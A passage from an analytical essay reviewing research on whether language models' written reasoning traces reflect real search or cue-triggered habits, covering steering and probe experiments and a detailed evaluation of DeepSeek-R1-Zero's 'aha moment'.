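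Handovers seem to work better between related models. *CoT-X* (2025) found stronger transfer within the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families than between them. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) had Llama's 8B model continue the work of its 70B model, and accuracy rose from 42% to 50% as the handover came later. With Google's Gemma 1B model continuing the same work, accuracy rose only from 36% to 42%, but that model is much smaller, so size may explain the difference. A family advantage fits the third answer, in which a trace works best for a model that uses text the way its writer does. Transfer between families also works, which suggests that models don't rely heavily on a private code of the kind Levy and colleagues describe, since an unrelated model could hardly use one.

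### Two models writing one trace

A more elaborate experiment splits the control of a trace between two models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, had a base model write the text while a reasoning model trained from it read along. The procedure at each token was as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the base model writes it.
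2. If they disagree, a classifier looks at the reasoning model's hidden state and picks one of between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result.
3. The researchers add a matching direction to the base model's hidden state, which pushes it towards that kind of reasoning, and the base model writes the next token.

Adding a direction in this way is called steering. For four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which had learned by reinforcement learning from their base models, the combination closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. The largest base model scored 61% on MATH-500, the combination 82% and the reasoning model 96%. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, the combination closed only about 8% of the gap on average. (The paper's figure of 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of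 training.)

The result depended heavily on which kind of reasoning was chosen. When Venhoff and colleagues chose it at random for one small and one large Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, the share of the gap that the combination closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. They conclude that the base models already have skills such as checking and planning, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one. The low figures for distilled models might mean that imitation teaches new kinds of reasoning, but the researchers acknowledge that their steering method may work less well on those models.

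The experiment places an important part of the control in the policy, since the base model had the same text to read and didn't take these steps by itself. But a cue-triggered routine can also determine when to take a step. Venhoff and colleagues call what the models learn "heuristics", and they never tested whether changing the goal would change the timing, so their result could describe either search or a well-trained set of habits.

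### Decisions that come before the reasoning

If the policy decides before it writes anything, a probe should be able to read the decision from its hidden state. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) on two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. More than 90% of the time, a probe applied just before the first reasoning token ranked a case that would end in a tool call above one that wouldn't. Its early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

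Part of the probe's success may come from easy cases. When none of the available tools suits the request, the question nearly determines the decision, and the probe may be detecting the mismatch rather than a decision. Steering gives better evidence. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. But the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that the initial state determined the outcome.

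A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool it had was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", then argued itself into setting the volume to 100. The trace reads as if the model had reconsidered what the user meant, but the researchers had pushed it towards that conclusion from outside.

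Even so, the written reasoning probably influenced the model's decisions. On one benchmark, steering against tool use changed 49% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 18% when it answered directly. Writing out a justification may have strengthened the effect of steering, although longer outputs also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a similar result for risky choices. Steering a model towards an emotion such as fear only during its reasoning often had much the same effect as steering it during both the reasoning and the final answer. The paper infers that much of the influence passes through the written reasoning. But steering also changes the hidden states that the model uses when it answers, so some of the influence may bypass the text. Giving the steered text to an unsteered copy of the model would show how much the text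 contributes.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also predicts answers from the state before the reasoning, with good accuracy on most of its tasks. It warns that steering may partly work by favouring a particular answer token at the end. *Why2Speak* (2026) found a later signal in a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still predicted the decision no better than a predictor that saw only the text of the problem, but at the end the probe was almost perfect. By then the model may have already written its decision, so the probe could have been detecting those words.

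### Easy questions and hard ones

Difficulty explains some of these differences. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B two sets of multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each trace, they compared what a probe could predict from the hidden states with what another language model could infer from the text.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could usually identify the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", R1 was over 90% confident of its choice from the beginning, according to the probe, yet it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe started close to chance and improved along with the text. R1's writing there seems to have helped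 it find the answer.

This fits the restriction in *The Library Theorem*. A model makes little use of the text it writes when it has already learned the answer, but otherwise needs that text to reach it. So there may be no general answer to where the search happens, even for a single model.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking coincide with real uncertainty. In R1's MMLU traces, such moments made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence, and 4.5% in the rest. Their abstract describes these moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large changes of belief, which seems too strong for a difference of about two to one. Easy questions could also produce both high confidence and few reconsiderations without one causing the other.

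It is even less clear whether the written reconsideration comes before or after the internal shift. On MMLU, R1 tended to write a reconsideration shortly after its internal confidence shifted, but it didn't on the harder questions. With GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration seemed to come first. These patterns changed depending on how large a shift had to be to count and how many steps were examined. The text may sometimes report a change of mind and sometimes cause one, but we can't reliably tell which from this experiment.

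### Maps and plans in a grid world

Decoding an answer is different from decoding a goal or plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for more of the structure a search should have. In its experiments, GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid with walls, shown as text, by choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

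In the first, behavioural tests, the model made more mistakes on bigger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a preference for one direction or layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model no longer had a reason to collect the key, but it still did so in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. This resembles outcome devaluation, because the key loses its value when the door is removed. The model mostly passes the first version, but its failures look like a habit, perhaps learned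 from the many games in which keys are useful.

Next they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's hidden states. Before the model reasoned, a probe classified about 75% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but identified walls poorly. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid, so some mistakes might come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from neglect of the goal. But the inaccuracy could also be in the probe, and with only four directions to choose from, some mistaken moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real grid explained the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed one.

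The probes for plans gave the most relevant result. A probe could identify the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better before the reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in reading the map also fell, from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

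This looks like what the third answer predicts. The policy begins with a rough map and the outline of a route, and writing turns them into a definite next move. However, after reasoning, the model gives nearly all its probability to one move, yet the probe fails to identify that move a third of the time. So when the probe doesn't find a long plan after the reasoning, the plan may still be there in a form the probe can't detect.

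The researchers also don't know whether the model uses the map they decoded. They replaced hidden states with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the states in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Replacing them in one layer, at the kind of token where the probes had found the map, didn't change the moves.

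### Why a trace is weak evidence of agency

These experiments best fit an account in which the policy disposes the model to pursue certain goals and determines when it plans or checks, while the text records the progress of the search on hard problems. If this is right, a trace that shows little sign of search is weak evidence that a model has little agency. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B almost never writes "wait", but it solves about as many MATH-500 problems as a distilled model of the same size that writes it constantly. A model could also be strongly disposed to pursue a goal but find the means so easily that it has nothing to work out in the text.

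A trace full of searching is weak evidence of high agency for much the same reason. R1 went through its options three times on a question it had apparently settled at once, and steering made a model reconsider its way into a useless tool call. Boppana and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how weak the evidence is. In 307 of the 522 MMLU traces, or 59%, the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point. Suppose a reader looks at one randomly chosen step of one randomly chosen trace and finds a reconsideration. The odds that the model was unsure at some point rise by a factor of 4.5/2.0:

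$$\frac{307}{215} \times \frac{4.5}{2.0} \approx 3.2$$

That is a probability of about 76%, up from 59%, so the reader has learned something, but not much. Being unsure of an answer is also very different from pursuing a goal.

What would remove a goal also depends partly on where the goal is. Deleting a trace destroys the record of one search, including the routes it had ruled out, but a goal in the policy comes back in the next conversation, whether or not the model mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of cognition in these systems differ in what they examine, and that an ability missing from a bare model can appear once the model has tools or other agents around it. A claim about agency should therefore specify whether it is about the policy, the policy with its trace, or the whole system. A single trace supports at most a claim about what happened on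 that attempt. To learn about the policy, a researcher has to run it many times with different goals and check what stays the same as the text changes.

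## A full judgement of one case: the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence that a model learned to deliberate is a passage from a single trace, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. It is a good case for the whole procedure because R1-Zero learned from outcomes alone and DeepSeek released the model's weights.

### The passage

The problem gives a number a greater than 1 and asks for the sum of the real solutions of

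$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

An intermediate version of R1-Zero squared both sides twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a gap in the printed text, the output continues with the three "wait"s, the "aha moment" and a statement that the model will re-evaluate the problem step by step.

Squaring adds false roots, so there is something to notice at this point. If a is 3, the four roots are 1, −2, about 2.3 and about −1.3, and only 1 satisfies the original equation. A solver who adds all four gets 0. The solver can avoid this by factoring the squared equation into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0 and discarding the roots that fail, which leaves (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

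None of this appears in the excerpt. After the "aha", the model restates the original equation, squares both sides exactly as before, and writes that it could square them again. The excerpt ends there. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show whether the model went on to find the false roots or what final answer it gave, so we can't tell whether the reflection corrected anything.

The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), prints the same excerpt with small changes to the model's words, such as "identify whether" in place of "identify if". The changes are harmless, but the January text is the better source for studying the wording.

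The definition of the "aha moment" also changed. In January, it was the point at which the model learned to spend more thinking time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. The journal version characterises it by a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait". This later claim is about thousands of training steps and is easier to check.

### Growth in length and in reflective words

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (the January report gave 71.0%), and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Three experts at DeepSeek listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold.

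Longer responses contain more of most words, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* measured the length of responses to 500 mathematics questions from R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Average length grew about eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero for correct responses, and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. If DeepSeek counted words per response, and responses to its own questions grew by a similar factor, reflective words became no more common per page and may have become up to a third rarer.

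"Wait" is an exception. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point. A trace that reconsiders at length and hits the limit gets no reward, so raising the limit could have led training to reward a long-winded habit. The published figures are too coarse to show whether the surge in "wait" began before the change. Guo and colleagues' *Nature* paper describes the growth in thinking time as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That isn't true of the jump, though it may be true of the steady growth before step 8,200.

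The training algorithm could also have lengthened the responses. In its usual form, it divides each trace's advantage by the trace's length. A wrong trace with an advantage of −0.6 gets −0.0006 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00015 if it has 4,000. Training therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong trace than in a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed this bias while training a small Qwen model. Responses still grew as the reward rose, but they stopped growing once the reward levelled off, and wrong responses became much shorter.

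If the bias had shaped R1-Zero strongly, its wrong responses should have grown more than its right ones. The wrong responses were 1.67 times as long as the right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterwards. This suggests the bias had a small effect, although the averages leave out the longest responses, which hit the length limit.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published a pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, within three weeks of DeepSeek's report. They gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from several families and looked for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" in the answers. Models from every family except Llama produced such phrases without any reinforcement learning.

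Liu and colleagues called many of these reflections superficial. In one Qwen model's responses they found four kinds: reflections that confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong one, changed a right one to a wrong one (12 became 4, for instance), or kept repeating without reaching an answer. They count the last two kinds as superficial. In a smaller Qwen model, most of the reflective phrases occurred in wrong responses. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smaller model solves only about a third of such problems with the same prompt format, so most phrases of any kind would occur in wrong responses.

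The pilot study didn't include R1-Zero's base model. The same team tested it a month later for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found that it reflected too. In one response, it writes "Aha!" and then derives an expression that it calls messy. In another, on Pascal's triangle, it writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", followed by a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. So the model could already write "aha" and "wait" in roughly the right places before DeepSeek began training it with reinforcement learning.

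It probably learned this from the web. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic data to the pretraining text, but that the text included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a "significant volume of reasoning trace data".

Reflection also grows during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 on six sets of problems. Each problem came with reasoning that contained a mistake, followed by "Wait,". The model corrected at least one inserted mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and at least one of its own in 154. This is an easy standard to meet, since any right answer counts as a correction and one of the sets has 9,070 items.

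The trends are more informative. The test used grade-school problems that were chosen because every checkpoint of the same size had previously got them wrong. The rate at which checkpoints acknowledged a mistake rose clearly with pretraining compute (correlation 0.75), while their accuracy rose much less reliably (0.32). Models seem to learn to say that something is wrong before they learn to fix it. However, corrections were bound to be rare on problems selected this way.

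The same experiment shows how "Wait," helps with inserted mistakes. Let e be the share of responses that acknowledge a mistake after "Wait,". Accuracy was then close to

$$e \times \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \times \text{acc}_{\text{no cue}}$$

where the first accuracy comes from replacing "Wait," with "Wait, I made a mistake" and the second from adding nothing. With invented values of 0.4 for e, 60% and 20%, accuracy would be 36%. The word apparently helps when it leads the model to acknowledge the mistake, and otherwise does nothing. That looks like a cue-triggered routine, and it was there before any reinforcement learning.

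### Whether training improved the checks

Training may still have turned a clumsy habit into something more useful. Liu and colleagues' pilot study, often cited as debunking the "aha moment", also concludes that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. The evidence comes from a small Qwen model learning Countdown. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish within the length limit and in the right format, and its responses got shorter. Then it began to retry more often, its responses got longer, and its reward rose.

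More retries can raise the reward even if the retries don't get better. If each attempt at a puzzle has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of solving it is 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten. The study counted reflections and rewards but never measured how often a reflection corrected an error, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven. Liu and colleagues also, in effect, attribute the longer responses to reward optimisation instead of emerging reflection, but these explanations hardly conflict if the reward works by encouraging retries.

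Gandhi and colleagues give better evidence that training is selective. They labelled four behaviours in Countdown traces: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After they taught a Llama model all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. A process that only amplified reflective-sounding text wouldn't obviously do this. But working backwards is the behaviour most plainly tied to the goal, and it was one of the two that weakened. Late in training, their Qwen model also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another, a form of search that a count of reflective words would have missed.

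Yang and colleagues argue that "aha" language adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. They measured the certainty of distilled R1 models by the average probability of each sentence. On harder Countdown puzzles the models became less certain, which fits the argument, but on harder logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars they became more certain. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models were repeating more of the given statements, and copied text is easy to predict. If certainty can rise or fall as problems get harder, depending on how much the model copies, it is weak evidence that the model is tracking difficulty.

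The evidence from 2026 is mixed. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of course in small models didn't become more useful during training. Gu and colleagues found that rewarding models for declining unanswerable questions reduced ineffective hesitation on answerable ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve how a model reflects, but R1-Zero's training included no reward for declining to answer.

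### A scorecard for R1-Zero

R1-Zero itself has undergone very few of the tests. The table separates those results from what its relatives suggest.

| Test | R1-Zero itself | Nearest relatives | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the behaviour | Tested: it reflects more often than its base model | – | Nothing about search or habit |
| Remove or add the words | Untested | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B does well almost without "wait" | The word isn't necessary |
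| Change the goal | Untested | DeepSeek-V3.2 barely reacts to a higher penalty for mistakes | Against search, but only for the decision to answer |
| Insert an obstacle | Untested | Reinforcement learning improved recovery in small Qwen models | Search or a broad routine |
| Score the checks | Partly tested: reflective responses are often no more accurate | R1-0528 corrects at least 14% of its wrong first answers | Against bare habit |
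| Look where checking cannot help | Untested | R1 writes more than twice as much when a number is missing | Weakly against search |
| Read the hidden state | Untested | R1 settles some easy questions early and keeps writing | Against search on easy questions |

The partial test in the fifth row is the comparison in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which used 100 responses per question. It found no benefit from reflection on nearly half of the questions, which is roughly what one would expect if reflection were unrelated to success. But if R1-Zero reflects mainly when an attempt is going badly, equal accuracy could mean that reflection rescued some attempts.

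There is also a problem with the detector. The team left "wait" off its keyword list because the word so often turned up without any reflection. If they used the same list here, the only accuracy test of R1-Zero's reflections ignores the word that now defines its "aha moment". (The famous passage would still qualify, but only because it also contains "reevaluate".)

### Why distilled models are poor stand-ins

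Most experiments use distilled models, which are several steps removed from R1-Zero. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on restyled traces from R1-Zero, keeping only correct and readable ones and preferring those with reflection and verification. It then ran two more rounds of reinforcement learning, with further fine-tuning in between, to produce R1. The distilled models were then trained to imitate traces from this process.

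The model trained on tidied versions of R1-Zero's traces differed from R1-Zero in accuracy as well as style. After the first fine-tuning step, it scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. DeepSeek attributes the initial drop to the small number of fine-tuning examples.

Findings about particular words transfer worst, because the restyling targeted the wording. If a distilled model fails without "wait", it may only be missing a cue it learned to copy. Findings about whether checks catch errors may transfer somewhat better, especially from R1, which has the same base model as R1-Zero and much the same kind of training. R1-0528 is a later version, though, and its checks may have improved.

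### Adding up the results

Some rows of the scorecard overlap, so a reader should group results with a common origin and count each group once. The distilled models learned from traces in R1's line of development, so if R1 and two distilled models all ramble over a question with a missing number, this is closer to one observation than to three. DeepSeek's January report and the *Nature* paper describe the same model, and Liu and colleagues' two studies share authors and methods.

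Some findings shouldn't count as evidence for either search or habit. For example, reflection in the base model is strong evidence that reinforcement learning didn't create reflection, but both search and habit could begin in pretraining.

The rest can go into a rough calculation. For each group, the reader estimates how likely the result would be under each hypothesis, multiplies the estimates, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. A result from a relative should count for less. If L is the estimate for the relative and w is the trust that R1-Zero resembles it, the discounted value is

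$$wL + (1 - w) \times 0.5$$

so that a relative with w = 0 has no influence. The table starts with equal odds for the three hypotheses and uses w = 0.6 for both relatives. The estimates are judgements, and other readers may want to change them.

| Evidence | Search | Cue-triggered routine | Bare habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reflective responses are often no more accurate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
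| R1-0528 fixes errors after its first answer | 0.9, discounted to 0.74 | 0.9, discounted to 0.74 | 0.1, discounted to 0.26 |
| R1 carries on when a number is missing | 0.3, discounted to 0.38 | 0.8, discounted to 0.68 | 0.8, discounted to 0.68 |
| Result | 23% | 52% | 25% |

Search gets 0.3 rather than something near zero in the third row because R1's training probably never rewarded stopping.

Counting the missing-number result three times, once for R1 and once for each of two distilled models, would cut the figure for search from 23% to 9% without adding any real new information. The weight w sets how much we trust evidence from related models. As w rises from 0 to 1, the leading explanation changes from bare habit, at 44%, to a useful routine, at 69%, while search stays between 21% and 25%. So the choice between habit and routine depends heavily on whether R1 is a fair substitute for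 R1-Zero, but the estimate for search depends more on the judgements in the table.

### The verdict

Reinforcement learning almost certainly didn't create R1-Zero's reflection, because the base model already produced "Aha!" and "Wait". About 95% confidence in this seems reasonable. It is about equally certain that training made reflection more frequent. Whether training also made individual checks better at catching errors is unknown, but the odds seem slightly better than even, given how much the model improved.

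A cue-triggered routine is the best single explanation for R1-Zero's reconsiderations in mathematics problems under DeepSeek's own prompt, with a probability of about 50%. That figure deserves little confidence, because nobody seems to have changed R1-Zero's goal partway through a problem and then looked at its checks. Kambhampati, the *Nature* reviewer, also told Science News that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models.

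The passage itself gives very little evidence either way about whether R1-Zero pursues goals. The model restarts a calculation with the same first step, in words much like those its base model could already write. The passage ends before we can see whether restarting helped.
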